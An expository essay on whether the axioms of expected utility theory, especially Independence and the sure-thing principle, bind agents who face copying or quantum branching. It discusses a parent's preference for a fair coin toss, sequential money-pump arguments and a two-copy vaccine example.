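# Rational constraints on preferences about copies and branching outcomes

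## Copies, branches and the axioms of rational choice

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and values. Under its standard version, expected utility theory, an agent facing uncertainty should multiply the value of each possible outcome of an option by that outcome's probability, add up the products, and choose the option with the largest sum. Philosophers and economists usually defend this rule indirectly. They argue for a few constraints on preferences, called axioms, and then prove that anyone whose preferences obey the axioms chooses as if following the rule.

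The people who framed these axioms had in mind an ordinary agent with one future, choosing among options whose possible outcomes are mutually exclusive. But a person might know that a machine will copy her tonight, so that tomorrow two people will remember being her. Or the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics might be true, in which case the world keeps dividing and everyone alive today has continuers in many of the resulting futures. Such agents can have preferences that seem to violate the usual axioms, and it takes some work to find out whether the preferences are irrational or the axioms have been misapplied.

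### Two ways of having several successors

A *copy* is one of two or more people who exist in the same world and continue the same earlier person's mind and memories. Suppose a machine scans Anna while she sleeps and builds a second body with the same brain structure, and so with the same memories and character. In the morning two people wake, and both remember going to bed as Anna. Both are copies, including the one who wakes in the old body. No existing machine can do this to a human being.

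The idea of branching comes from quantum mechanics, which can describe a particle as being in a superposition of two states, "spin up" and "spin down", each with a number called an amplitude. On the textbook account, a measurement yields one result or the other. On the Everett (or many-worlds) interpretation, the equations that govern the particle also govern the apparatus and the experimenter, and both results occur. A *branch* is one of the real, non-interacting futures into which the world divides on this interpretation.

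Each branch has a *weight*, the squared size of its amplitude. If the amplitudes are √(2/3) for up and √(1/3) for down, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2009) considers an experimenter whose own branch already has weight w₀. If the later branches in which X happens have total weight w, then the probability of X for that experimenter is supposed to be w/w₀. Physicists call this treatment of weight as probability the Born rule. The dispute is over how any number could serve as a probability when every outcome occurs, not over which number it would be. Physicists still disagree about whether the Everett interpretation is true, so everything below about branches is conditional on it.

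A *successor* is any later person, whether a copy or an inhabitant of a branch, who continues the person now choosing. In both copying and branching, the chooser has several successors, and all of them are real. Wallace thinks this gives her no reason to care less about any of them. He argues that a future self is hers because of causal and structural relations between its life and her own, and that these relations hold just as well with several future selves at once.

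One can disagree with him on this and still use decision theory. The philosopher Huw Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, points out that the theory requires an agent who cares how things turn out, but not one who will be around to see it. A dying parent can choose rationally among futures for a child. The utilities in that choice measure how much the parent values the child's happiness now, not how much the child will value it. So we need not settle whether Anna "survives" as either copy. Her choice depends on how much she cares tonight about what happens to each of them.

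One important difference between copying and branching is that copies share a world. They can meet, quarrel over the flat, lend each other money, and do each other lasting harm. Inhabitants of different branches cannot interact, and Wallace notes that no agent living in one branch could bring about recoherence, the process that would reunite it with another. Before branching, Anna may still care about how things stand across her branches taken together, but none of her successors will ever be affected by what happens in another's branch.

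Unlike copies, branches are also hard to count. They separate through decoherence, the process by which interaction with the surroundings stops the parts of a superposition from interfering with one another. Wallace stresses that decoherence does not fix how finely to divide the result. A finer division gives more branches but describes the same physics. Branching also happens constantly, by his estimate at least trillions of times a second, though he adds that any count is arbitrary. Weight avoids this problem because the weights of the pieces add up to 2/3 however finely one divides the spin-up part of the world.

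With copies, by contrast, there are definitely two people in Anna's flat, but the description of the machine doesn't assign a weight to either of them. She may well decide to count them equally, but that would be a decision about how to care, or perhaps about how to divide her beliefs, and she could not check it by measuring anything.

### The axioms

The best-known axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published them in 1944. Their agent ranks lotteries, that is, options that lead to various prizes with known probabilities. Write A ≼ B when the agent finds B at least as good as A, A ≺ B when the agent strictly prefers B, and A ~ B when the agent is indifferent. Write {pA, (1−p)C} for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. The axioms are then:

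- *Completeness.* For any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The agent can compare any two options.
- *Transitivity.* If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. The ranking contains no circles.
- *Continuity.* If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p for which {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. Preferences do not jump, so that a strict preference survives a small enough change in the probabilities.
- *Independence.* For any C and any p above zero, A ≼ B exactly when {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}. Mixing the same thing, in the same proportion, into two options does not change their order.

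The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example of how to derive numerical utilities from such preferences. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. To measure where Bangkok falls between the other two, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over Amsterdam and Cardiff, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when that chance is 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, the lottery has a utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, and so does Bangkok. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would get 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. For the same reason, the utilities can't be compared between people. Two travellers with exactly these preferences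 may differ greatly in how much a trip to Cardiff means to them.

Each of the four axioms can be disputed even for agents with one future. Many philosophers doubt that reason requires Completeness, since a sensible person might have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. Continuity seems to imply that some small risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. People do take such risks when they cross roads to pick up ten-dollar bills, although the implication sounds wrong at first.

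Transitivity has a stronger defence, the money pump argument. Suppose someone has A, likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. She will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. She ends up with A again but less money, having agreed to every trade.

The most famous counterexample is to Independence, and the French economist Maurice Allais put it forward in 1953. In the Encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets at random.

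| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
| L₂ | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁, because L₂ is safe, and L₃ to L₄, because the extra risk of L₃ seems slight. Yet within each pair, the last column is the same for both options, and if we ignore that column, L₁ is the same as L₃ and L₂ is the same as L₄. No utilities fit both preferences, because preferring L₂ to L₁ requires that 0.34 × u($2400) be greater than 0.33 × u($2500) + 0.01 × u($0), and preferring L₃ to L₄ requires that it be smaller.

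Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage wanted to derive them from preferences as well. He distinguished *states* of the world, which are outside the agent's control, from *consequences*, which are what the agent cares about. An *act* assigns a consequence to every state. For example, going out without an umbrella assigns a miserable walk to rain and a comfortable one to dry weather. We can then infer people's probabilities from the bets they prefer. If Anna would rather bet on rain than on sunshine for the same prize, she thinks rain is more likely.

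Savage's counterpart of Independence is the *sure-thing principle*. Let E be some event, such as rain, and consider four acts:

| | If E | If not E |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

If the agent finds g at least as good as f, she must find g′ at least as good as f′. The acts in each pair differ only in what happens if E occurs, and they differ in the same way in both pairs, so the outcome they share if E does not occur should not affect her choice.

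Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker later built a theory in which acts, states and consequences are all propositions. The agent ranks propositions by how desirable their truth would be, given the probabilities of the different ways they could be true. The theory replaces the sure-thing principle with a weaker axiom, Averaging. Under this axiom, if p and q are incompatible, "p or q" ranks no higher than the better of the two and no lower than the worse.

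### What a representation theorem proves

A representation theorem shows that preferences satisfying axioms like these can be described numerically. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries obey their four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. Savage's theorem gives a probability function as well as a utility function. Both theorems are mathematical results that nobody seriously contests.

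People do dispute how decision theorists use these theorems. Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015) lays out the usual argument. It starts from the premise that every axiom is either something all sensible people should accept or a technical condition of no great significance. The theorem then shows that anyone who satisfies the axioms has preferences with an expected-utility form. The argument concludes that rationality requires beliefs and desires of that form. The theorem supplies only the middle step, so someone who thinks it reasonable to violate Independence can accept the whole proof and still violate Independence.

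It helps to classify each axiom, as Bradley does, as either a principle of rational preference or a structural axiom, which an agent can violate without being irrational. Among Savage's axioms, he finds only two unambiguous candidates for principles of rational preference, transitivity and the sure-thing principle. He considers completeness structural because, although the proof needs it, an agent does not make a mistake merely by having no opinion about some pair of options. He says the same of Savage's assumption that the agent can rank every conceivable assignment of consequences to states, including absurd ones.

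The theorems also don't guarantee that the numbers measure what they are supposed to measure. Wallace observes that someone can give a probability of 99/100 to heads on an apparently fair coin without breaking any axiom. Bradley raises a subtler problem, which becomes pressing when there are several successors. Suppose Savage's method assigns Anna a probability of 3/4 for rain and 1/4 for dry weather. We could describe her equally well as giving each a probability of 1/2 if we also multiplied all her utilities in rain by 1.5 and those in dry weather by 0.5. Since 1/2 × 1.5 = 3/4 and 1/2 × 0.5 = 1/4, every option keeps its value, and the new description predicts the same choices.

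For an agent with one future this looks like a curiosity, since Anna surely thinks that it will probably rain, and does not care three times as much about what she gets on wet days. But if the two columns are branches with weights 3/4 and 1/4, and Anna knows all the relevant physics, she is certain that both branches will exist. The figure 3/4 can then hardly express a belief that one of them will occur and the other won't, and it may express only how much she cares about her successors in that branch. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls weights of that sort a "caring measure". Other defenders of Everett say that Anna can still be uncertain, in some sense, about which branch she will find herself in. Price finds Greaves's version more promising, though he has objections to it as well. He also argues, rightly it seems, that an axiom about what is more or less *likely* presupposes that likelihood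 makes sense for an agent who expects every result, so the axiom cannot be used to show that it does.

### When more than one outcome is real

The usual argument for Independence can be illustrated with a coin toss. Anna must choose between two lotteries. One gives her A on heads and C on tails, and the other gives her B on heads and C on tails. If the coin lands tails, her choice makes no difference. If it lands heads, C does not happen, so it can hardly make A better or worse. She therefore only needs to consider whether she prefers A to B. This argument assumes what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls separability, which means that what an outcome in one state adds to the value of an option does not depend on what the option would have brought in other states.

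People who share Allais's preferences already resist this in one of two ways. Some say that winning nothing hurts more if one could have had $2400 for certain, and that this regret is part of the outcome that occurs. Others, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak, hold that an agent may reasonably give weight to the risk in an option as a whole. Both groups can accept that only one of the outcomes will be real.

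Copying changes this, because both outcomes happen. Suppose Anna would prefer a single successor to learn the violin rather than the cello. She then finds out that there will be two copies, and that one will learn the violin whatever she decides. She chooses the cello for the other, so that the two can play duets. If a half in the notation above can stand for "one copy of the two", she has violated Independence. She prefers violin to cello, but prefers a half-and-half mixture of cello and violin to the same mixture of violin and violin. It would be odd to call her confused, because the step "C never happens" in the argument is false in her case, where C is the other copy learning the violin.

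Anna's successors on different Everettian branches cannot play duets, but she could still prefer a future in which each instrument is played by at least one of them. Price argues that she can rationally have preferences of this general kind. When all the outcomes of a measurement are real, agents can have a new kind of preference, about the whole spread of outcomes, and he sees no rational requirement to rank such spreads by a weighted average. Wallace disagrees and offers a representation theorem for branching agents that is meant to rule out every other ranking. His argument depends on premises specific to branching, which need separate examination.

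This doubt is limited, since an axiom that loses one justification may have others, and the old justification can still apply when there are several successors. Suppose an ordinary coin toss decides whether Anna's copies will get two violins or a violin and a cello. Only one of these arrangements will come about, so the familiar argument applies to them as it would to any pair of prizes. What happens to one successor is a *local outcome*, and what happens to all of them together is a *global outcome*. Global outcomes still exclude one another, but it is a mistake to treat the local outcomes within a single global outcome as though they did too. This distinction helps less on the Everett interpretation, because a quantum coin toss is itself a branching in which both results occur. The only possibilities that still exclude one another there come from ignorance, as when Anna does not know how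 the experimenter has prepared the particle.

### Three possible verdicts

If an agent's preference about her successors seems to break an axiom, one possible verdict is that *the preference is irrational*, because the axiom binds her and she has violated it. A representation theorem cannot establish this by itself, for the reasons already given. Establishing it requires an argument that she goes wrong by her own standards, as the money pump argument is meant to show for circular preferences.

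Another verdict is that *the outcomes were described too coarsely*. Bradley gives the example of health insurance. If a table lists only sums of money, a buyer who values money more in sickness than in health will look inconsistent. The inconsistency disappears once the consequences include her state of health. But a determined defender could excuse any preference this way, so the verdict needs limits.

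The remaining verdict is that *the axiom does not apply*. Bradley writes that the theory is "not false, but inapplicable" to decisions that nobody can fit into a table of states and consequences. He also reports the philosopher John Broome's observation that an act's consequences may be spread over times, places and people as well as over states of the world. Copies are people, so entering them in the columns of Savage's table treats a spread over people as a spread over possibilities, but the sure-thing principle is only about possibilities.

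Anna's preference for duets appears to violate Independence, but the charge of irrationality looks weak, because it is hard to see how anyone could exploit her or get her to admit to an error. One can say that "learns the cello" was too coarse a description, and that the outcome she wants is "learns the cello, with a violinist for a copy". She then satisfies Independence, but the value of one successor's life depends partly on a fact about somebody else's. Alternatively, one can say that "one copy of the two" was never a probability, so she was not choosing between lotteries and Independence did not apply. This clears her just as completely but gives up more, because without the axiom no theorem guarantees that her concern for her successors can be written as a weighted sum.

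## Why a parent may prefer to toss a coin

Anna could want duets only because she was going to have two successors. But a preference of nearly the same form occurs in ordinary families, and economists and philosophers have argued about it for more than half a century. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving the treat to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, yet she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either child directly.

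The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of case in 1967 as an objection to using expected utility theory for social decisions. He compared a policy that is certain to benefit one person with a policy that gives two people an equal chance of the same benefit, and he thought that a society could reasonably prefer the second. He accepted the sure-thing principle for individuals, who may care only about final outcomes, but thought that a society also cares about how it makes its choices. The example of the mother comes from a later paper by the economist Machina (1989), *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, which defends people who violate Independence. The same pattern can arise between two real copies of one person, and a question of fairness can arise between branches, but the family is the simplest case to study.

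Her preference has to be strict, because no axiom forbids tossing a coin between options she likes equally. Plenty of people do that just to get the decision over with. This mother, however, would pay a penny to use the coin. Suppose also that the children will never learn how she decided, so she isn't paying to avoid a quarrel. She would pay because she thinks tossing is fairer.

The mother's preference for the toss violates Independence. Let A be the outcome in which Abigail gets the treat and B the outcome in which Benjamin gets it. Under Independence, mixing B in equal parts into both options should not change their order. A then becomes the toss {½A, ½B}, and B becomes {½B, ½B}, which is just B. The mother finds B at least as good as A, so Independence requires her to find B at least as good as the toss, but she prefers the toss. Assigning utilities to A and B cannot capture this preference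 either. If each is worth 10, the toss is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, and whatever number we choose, the toss is worth no more than A or B.

Savage's sure-thing principle leads to the same place.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to Benjamin | B | B |
| Toss for it | A | B |

The two acts have the same outcome if the coin lands tails, so she should choose by comparing their outcomes on heads. Those outcomes are A and B, and she is indifferent between them.

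### Putting the toss into the outcome

One can reply that the table omits what the mother cares about. Benjamin winning the treat in a fair toss is a different outcome from his mother simply handing it to him. Write A* and B* for the outcomes in which Abigail or Benjamin wins the treat in a fair toss, and keep A and B for those in which their mother hands it over without one. The toss is then a lottery between A* and B*. If A and B are worth 10 each, and A* and B* are worth 12 each, the toss is worth 12, so she prefers it and still satisfies Independence.

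This seems a fair description of what is on her mind, but anybody can do the same. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences look circular. But he may explain that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, and not when the alternative is Rome. Staying at home then counts as two different outcomes, and his preferences are no longer circular.

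That may be a good explanation. But if an agent may always count the same outcome as different depending on what else was on offer, then no sequence of choices can violate Transitivity. The victim of a money pump can say that she ended up with something different from what she started with, namely "A for a penny when I could have kept A for free". No choices could violate Independence either, so saying that someone obeys the axioms would tell us nothing about that person.

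John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we should count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The mother's distinction passes this test because a reasonable person may care whether both children had a chance. Someone who distinguished between Benjamin's winning with an old coin and his winning with a new one would fail it, unless he could explain why the coin's age should matter.

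In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson amends Broome's rule slightly, so that two outcomes are the same exactly when reason requires indifference between them. If two outcomes are so unlike each other that a rational person could neither prefer one nor be indifferent, Broome's rule would absurdly treat them as the same, since no preference between them is permissible.

Gustafsson also requires us to name the feature that makes the difference. The man who stays at home may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about the mere fact that he could have gone mountaineering. We can therefore ask how he ranks mountaineering against staying at home when staying home wouldn't be cowardly. If he still prefers mountaineering, his preferences are circular. So under the rule, a longer description of the outcomes isn't enough to excuse his preferences.

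One drawback of Broome's rule is that we must know which preferences are reasonable before we can tell whether an agent has violated an axiom. The axioms of decision theory then don't work like the rules of logic, because we can't apply them without considering what the preferences are about. That fits badly with an approach like Bradley's, on which principles of rationality demand only consistency and never dictate what a person should value. But Broome thinks a theory that puts no limits on what people may care about can't demand consistency either, because any apparent inconsistency will disappear when the outcomes are redescribed.

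The emptiness worry looks serious to me only as a worry about unlimited re-description — and the mother needs very little.

 She asks for one distinction, and she can give a reason for it that most people would accept.

### Outcomes that no act could deliver

The new description causes a technical problem for Savage's theorem. Savage assumes that his agent can rank assignments of consequences to states, including *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. He uses the agent's ranking of these acts to define which consequences the agent prefers. His way of inferring probabilities from bets also requires that any consequence be available as a prize in any state.

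Now let the consequence be B*, in which Benjamin wins the treat in a fair toss. The constant act for B* would have to deliver B* in every state, which is impossible in states with no coin toss. Adding a coin toss to every state doesn't help, because the constant act would then give Benjamin the treat on both heads and tails. The toss wouldn't be fair, so the outcome wouldn't be B*. Whether an outcome is B* depends partly on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, and the constant act changes that.

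Broome calls Savage's assumption the "rectangular field assumption", because it lets us fill in every cell of the table however we like. Bradley describes a more general conflict behind the problem, between three demands that are manageable alone but very hard to meet together. Savage wants the value of a consequence not to depend on the state in which it occurs, which pushes us towards finer descriptions of consequences. He also wants each act to have a definite consequence in each state, which is easier to arrange with coarse descriptions. Finally, he needs consequences to be logically independent of states, so we can't write the state into the consequence.

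The mother could perhaps try to imagine and rank a world in which Benjamin wins a fair toss that never took place. But it is hard to see why rationality should require her ranking of impossibilities to have any particular structure, so she has little reason to obey the conclusion of a theorem that depends on such a ranking. If she values fairness in general, the problem is smaller, because Benjamin could get the treat fairly without a toss if Abigail had the previous treat. This makes some of the acts the theorem needs possible, but not those in which both children have an equal claim today and there is no toss.

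### Valuing chances and what might have been

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory avoids the problem because it has no constant acts. The agent ranks propositions, and she need not rank contradictions such as "Benjamin wins a fair toss and nobody tosses a coin". If p and q are incompatible, the desirability of "p or q" is

Des(p or q) = [P(p) × Des(p) + P(q) × Des(q)] / [P(p) + P(q)].

"The mother tosses fairly for the treat" can be true in two equally probable ways, A* and B*. If both have a desirability of 12, so does the toss. The theory does not require A* to be as desirable as A.

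Averaging still implies that the toss can't be better than both of its possible outcomes. Suppose the mother prefers tossing to giving either child the treat directly, but thinks that Abigail's winning the toss is no better than just giving Abigail the treat, and likewise for Benjamin. She then violates Averaging. The theory lets her value fairness, but only as part of the outcome, as a fact about how the child got the treat.

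Bradley and the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson have developed this approach in two papers. *How Valuable Are Chances?* (2015) adds propositions about chances to Jeffrey's framework. They call an agent "chance neutral" if, given that something happens, she doesn't care how probable it was beforehand. They prove that a chance-neutral agent whose beliefs follow the known chances will rank lotteries as von Neumann and Morgenstern require, but they argue that a rational agent need not be chance neutral. The mother, for example, isn't chance neutral, because even given that Benjamin gets the treat, she cares whether Abigail had a chance of getting it.

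*Counterfactual Desirability* (2017) adds propositions about what would have happened otherwise. The mother can now value the combination "Benjamin gets the treat, and Abigail would have got it if the coin had landed heads". This improves on attaching the word "fairly" to an outcome, because the theory itself can express what makes the toss fair.

These theories give up some of what made Savage's attractive. In Jeffrey and Bolker's version, an agent's preferences don't generally determine her probabilities, since several combinations of probabilities and desirabilities can fit the same ranking. Without chance neutrality, we also can't calculate the value of a lottery from the values of its prizes alone, because we need to know how much the agent values the chances themselves. The theories are also so permissive that someone with Allais's preferences can satisfy them by disliking "nothing,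 when $2400 was certain" more than "nothing, when nothing was likely anyway". They don't settle whether it is reasonable to care about that difference, which is the question Broome's rule was meant to answer.

### A sequential argument for Independence

Defenders of Independence also argue from series of choices. They aim to show that anyone who violates the axiom will, in some possible situation, act against her own preferences. Gustafsson (2020) gives a careful version of this argument in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*.

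It is easiest to argue against someone who strictly prefers one thing to another and then reverses her preference when both are part of a mixture. The mother is indifferent between Abigail getting the treat and Benjamin getting it, so Gustafsson uses a small cost to turn her indifference into a strict preference. Let A⁻ be the outcome in which Abigail gets the treat and the mother loses a penny, and B⁻ the same for Benjamin. As before, the descriptions are coarse and don't mention fairness.

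1. The mother is indifferent between A and B, and prefers the toss {½A, ½B} to B.
2. A strict preference survives a small enough cost, and a penny is small enough here. So she also prefers {½A⁻, ½B⁻} to B.
3. She prefers A to A⁻, which is the same except for the lost penny. Since she likes B as much as A, she prefers B to A⁻.
4. She prefers {½A⁻, ½B} to {½A⁻, ½B⁻}, because it saves her the penny on tails. Given step 2, she therefore prefers {½A⁻, ½B} to B.

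She now prefers B to A⁻, but prefers an even mixture of A⁻ and B to an even mixture of B and B.

Suppose that Benjamin gets the treat if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the parent can either give the treat to Benjamin for nothing or pay a penny to give it to Abigail. Before the toss, she can plan to choose Abigail on heads, which gives her the prospect {½A⁻, ½B}, or plan to choose Benjamin, which gives her B for certain. By step 4, she prefers the first plan. But if the coin lands heads, then by step 3 she prefers to give the treat to Benjamin. She must then act against either her earlier preference, by giving the treat to Benjamin, or her later one, by giving it to Abigail.

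Gustafsson adds two principles to conclude that the mother's preferences are irrational. The first is that it is irrational to follow a plan if, at some point one could reach, one prefers the prospect of another available plan. The second is that rational preferences do not force anyone to be irrational in any possible situation, however unlikely.

The assumptions in the numbered steps are fairly mild. Gustafsson points out that even Buchak, who defends Allais's preferences, accepts a stronger dominance principle than the one in step 4. To rule out every violation of Independence, Gustafsson also has to assume Completeness, because an agent with no view about how some options compare can violate Independence in other ways.

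*Money-Pump Arguments* shows how the conflict can cost the mother money. Before the toss, a neighbour offers, for one more penny, to take over the toss and give the treat to whichever child wins. The mother foresees that if she declines, she will give the treat to Benjamin even on heads, so declining amounts to choosing B. She prefers a real toss even at the extra cost, so she pays. Yet she could have declined and then given the treat to Abigail on heads, which would have left her a penny better off however the coin landed.

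One might think the parent is right to pay the neighbour a penny, given what she expects herself to do. Gustafsson would agree, since he objects to the preferences that make the neighbour's help worth paying for.

### Why she doesn't toss again

Machina continues the story past the toss. The coin lands heads, and Abigail is about to get the treat. Benjamin objects that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat outright, so by her own preference she should toss again. His mother refuses because he has already had his chance.

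The parent is surely right to refuse another toss. If she agreed to one more whenever Abigail won, Abigail would need two heads in a row to get the treat, and her chance would fall from 1/2 to 1/4. If the parent agreed to another toss whenever either child lost, she would never hand over the treat. Because she values a fair toss, she has a reason to hold one and then abide by the result.

The same reply applies to Gustafsson's situation. When the coin lands heads, the parent prefers to give the treat to Abigail, even at the cost of a penny, because Abigail has won it. Step 3 concerned a choice made without a toss, and the argument assumes that the parent will have the same preference after a toss. The economist Peter Hammond used "consequentialism" for the assumption that only what can still happen should affect a choice, which is different from the ethical theory of that name. According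 to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), Machina objects that this assumption is essentially the separability that people who reject expected utility theory already deny, applied to a series of choices. An argument that starts from this assumption is therefore unlikely to persuade them.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson accepts that the mother is rational but denies that she has to look back at possibilities that are now closed. If she cares about fairness, then Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. After the coin lands heads, the mother prefers one of the outcomes still open to her. On this account she never violated Independence, whereas Machina holds that she was right to violate it.

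Gustafsson's account saves the axiom, but it also undermines the sequential argument against the mother. On tails, Benjamin gets the treat, but he gets it fairly only if his mother would not have given it to him on heads too. The outcome on tails therefore depends on her plan for heads, so the two plans no longer share the outcome B, as the argument requires them to. Gustafsson lists the possibility of the situation among his premises, and grants that a finely described outcome may not fit into every series of choices. In the mother's case that premise is false, for the same reason that the constant act for B* was impossible.

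So Machina's reply works for the parent, however one describes the outcomes. It may not work for everyone who violates Independence. Someone with Allais's preferences may also make a plan that later stops appealing to her. Before the draw, when she will probably win nothing whatever she chooses, she plans to gamble on the $2500 if one of tickets 1 to 34 is drawn. Once such a ticket comes up, she can have $2400 for certain, and she would rather take it. If she sticks to the plan, she needs a reason to care about risks that have already passed. Gustafsson thinks she has none and is like someone who finishes a bad meal because she has paid for it.

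*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) offers her a defence. If she values certain kinds of uncertain prospect for their own sake, and not only for their possible outcomes, then her behaviour over a series of choices doesn't show that she has failed by her own standards. That may be right, but it relies on a less familiar kind of value than the mother's. The mother can point to Abigail, who won the toss and would have a legitimate complaint if her brother got the treat.

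## Two copies and two vaccines

The mother's coin lands only one way, so only one child gets the treat. In a 2009 post on the web forum LessWrong, *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, the computer engineer Wei Dai described a choice of nearly the same form in which both outcomes occur.

A machine copies Anna in her sleep, and the two copies wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A injects whoever presses it with vaccine A, and button B does the same with vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original, who woke in Anna's old body, and vaccine B to the clone, who woke in the new one. Neither copy knows which she is. Both want at least one of them to be immune, and Dai concludes that they should press C.

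Dai gives no probabilities, so suppose that exactly one vaccine works and that each is equally likely to work. Suppose also that the copies, who have the same mind and the same evidence, press the same button.

| Both press | If vaccine A works | If vaccine B works | Chance that at least one is immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | both immune | neither immune | 1/2 |
| B | neither immune | both immune | 1/2 |
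| C | only the original immune | only the clone immune | 1 |

C is plainly the right button. Yet there is a natural way of describing the choice on which anyone who prefers C violates Independence.

### The apparent breach

When Anna wanted her copies to play duets, the half in "a half-and-half mixture" meant one of the two copies, so it was easy to deny that it was a probability. That is harder to deny here, because each copy can think "there is a 50% chance that I am the original". This is a degree of belief, which philosophers call a self-locating probability. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) represents such beliefs with centred worlds, which are pairs of a world and somebody in it. A copy who knows everything about the world w except which person she is assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of ⟨w, original⟩ and ⟨w, clone⟩.

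If we describe the outcomes locally, A means "I get vaccine A" and B means "I get vaccine B". Pressing C then gives each copy the lottery {½A, ½B}. She has no reason to favour either vaccine, so she is indifferent between A and B. Independence then requires her to be indifferent between each of them and the mixture, but she strictly prefers C, just as the mother strictly prefers the toss.

When a commenter asked where exactly the breach was, Dai answered with a pair of substitutions. Let p be the probability of being the original. Putting first A and then B in the place of the shared prize, Independence implies that

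{pB, (1−p)A} ≺ {pA, (1−p)A} exactly when {pB, (1−p)B} ≺ {pA, (1−p)B}.

The comparison on the right holds, because it is better for the original to get A and the clone to get B than for both to get B. The comparison on the left fails, because it is worse for both to get A than for each to get a different vaccine. Under Independence, both comparisons must match her ranking of A and B, whatever that is, so they must match each other. The derivation therefore doesn't assume a preference for A over B, although another commenter objected that it does.

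Changing the 50% or giving the two copies different utilities would not repair the calculation. A remark in the same discussion helps show why. Two people with three buttons each can make nine combinations of choices, but listing each person's options separately gives only six entries, and values for six entries can't express every ranking of nine combinations. The vaccines are a smaller example of this. Suppose the value of the result is a weighted sum of one number for the original's vaccine and one for the clone's, with any weights we like. The value of "both get A" plus the value of "both get B" must then equal the value of "original A, clone B" plus the value of "original B, clone A", because each side adds up the same four numbers. But the first total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the second is 1 + 1 = 2, and no probability of being the original can make them equal.

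### Why a local outcome may have no utility of its own

We can evaluate an act one state at a time because only one state is actual. Dai argues that we can't always evaluate it one location at a time, because two locations in the same world can affect each other, either physically or through somebody's preferences.

The vaccines interact only through preferences. The clone's injection does nothing to the original's body, but if the clone has had vaccine A, it is better for the original to have vaccine B, and if the clone has had B, it is better for the original to have A. "I get vaccine A" therefore has no fixed utility. One commenter imagined a physical interaction involving three buttons. The first pays $100, the second pays $1000 if the money is still in its box, and the third destroys the $1000 beforehand. The $1000 button is better than the $100 button on its own. But someone who thinks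 her own press is likely enough to be the one that destroys the money would rather combine that risk with the $100 button, since the $1000 may be gone.

*The Early Debates*, a page on the history of economics from HET Website, gives an example that shows how unusual this is. One travel agency offers a chance of a ticket to Paris, another offers a chance of a ticket to London, and both offer the same chance of vouchers for London theatres. A customer who wins the vouchers gets no plane ticket, so the vouchers give someone who prefers Paris no reason to choose the London agency. If two copies received the prizes, however, one could win the London ticket and the other the vouchers, and together they would have a trip to the theatre.

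Dai (2002) had already made a mistake of this kind, and corrected it in a message to a mailing list. Two copies of a person must each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are, and the person keeps both prizes. Option 1 wins a good television for the first copy and a stereo for the second. Option 2 wins a worse television for the first and a good one for the second. The good television has a utility of 10, the worse one 9 and the stereo 5. A copy who averages over the prizes she might win gets 7.5 for option 1 and 9.5 for option 2. But if both copies choose option 2, the person ends up with two televisions, though she would prefer a television and a stereo.

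The averages would have been right if she had valued each prize separately, and the same is true of the vaccines. If each copy cared only about her own immunity, every button would give her a 1/2 chance of it, and she would be indifferent between all three, as Independence requires. She would also be indifferent if she wanted as many immune people as possible and counted each person equally, because every button would produce one immune person on average. The conflict with Independence arises when she wants *at least one* immune copy, because the benefit of a second then depends on whether the first is immune.

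### Counting what happens to both

The obvious remedy is to use global outcomes, such as "the original gets A and the clone gets B". Each button then leads to one global outcome, leaving only ordinary uncertainty about which vaccine works. Independence applies to this uncertainty as usual. C scores 1, A and B each score 1/2, and Independence is no longer violated.

But the self-locating probability has also dropped out of the calculation, which gives the same answer whether a copy is 50% or 90% confident that she is the original. Dai presents this as a dilemma. If the outcomes are local, they have no utilities of their own, and if they are global, the self-locating probability plays no role in the calculation. We can't keep both the utilities and the probability by putting global outcomes into {pA, (1−p)C} and reading p as self-locating, because the formula would then assign two different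 complete outcomes to one world. Dai concluded that self-locating probabilities need some new meaning, defined by their use in decisions, and that until they have one, it isn't clear what people are disagreeing about when they argue over them.

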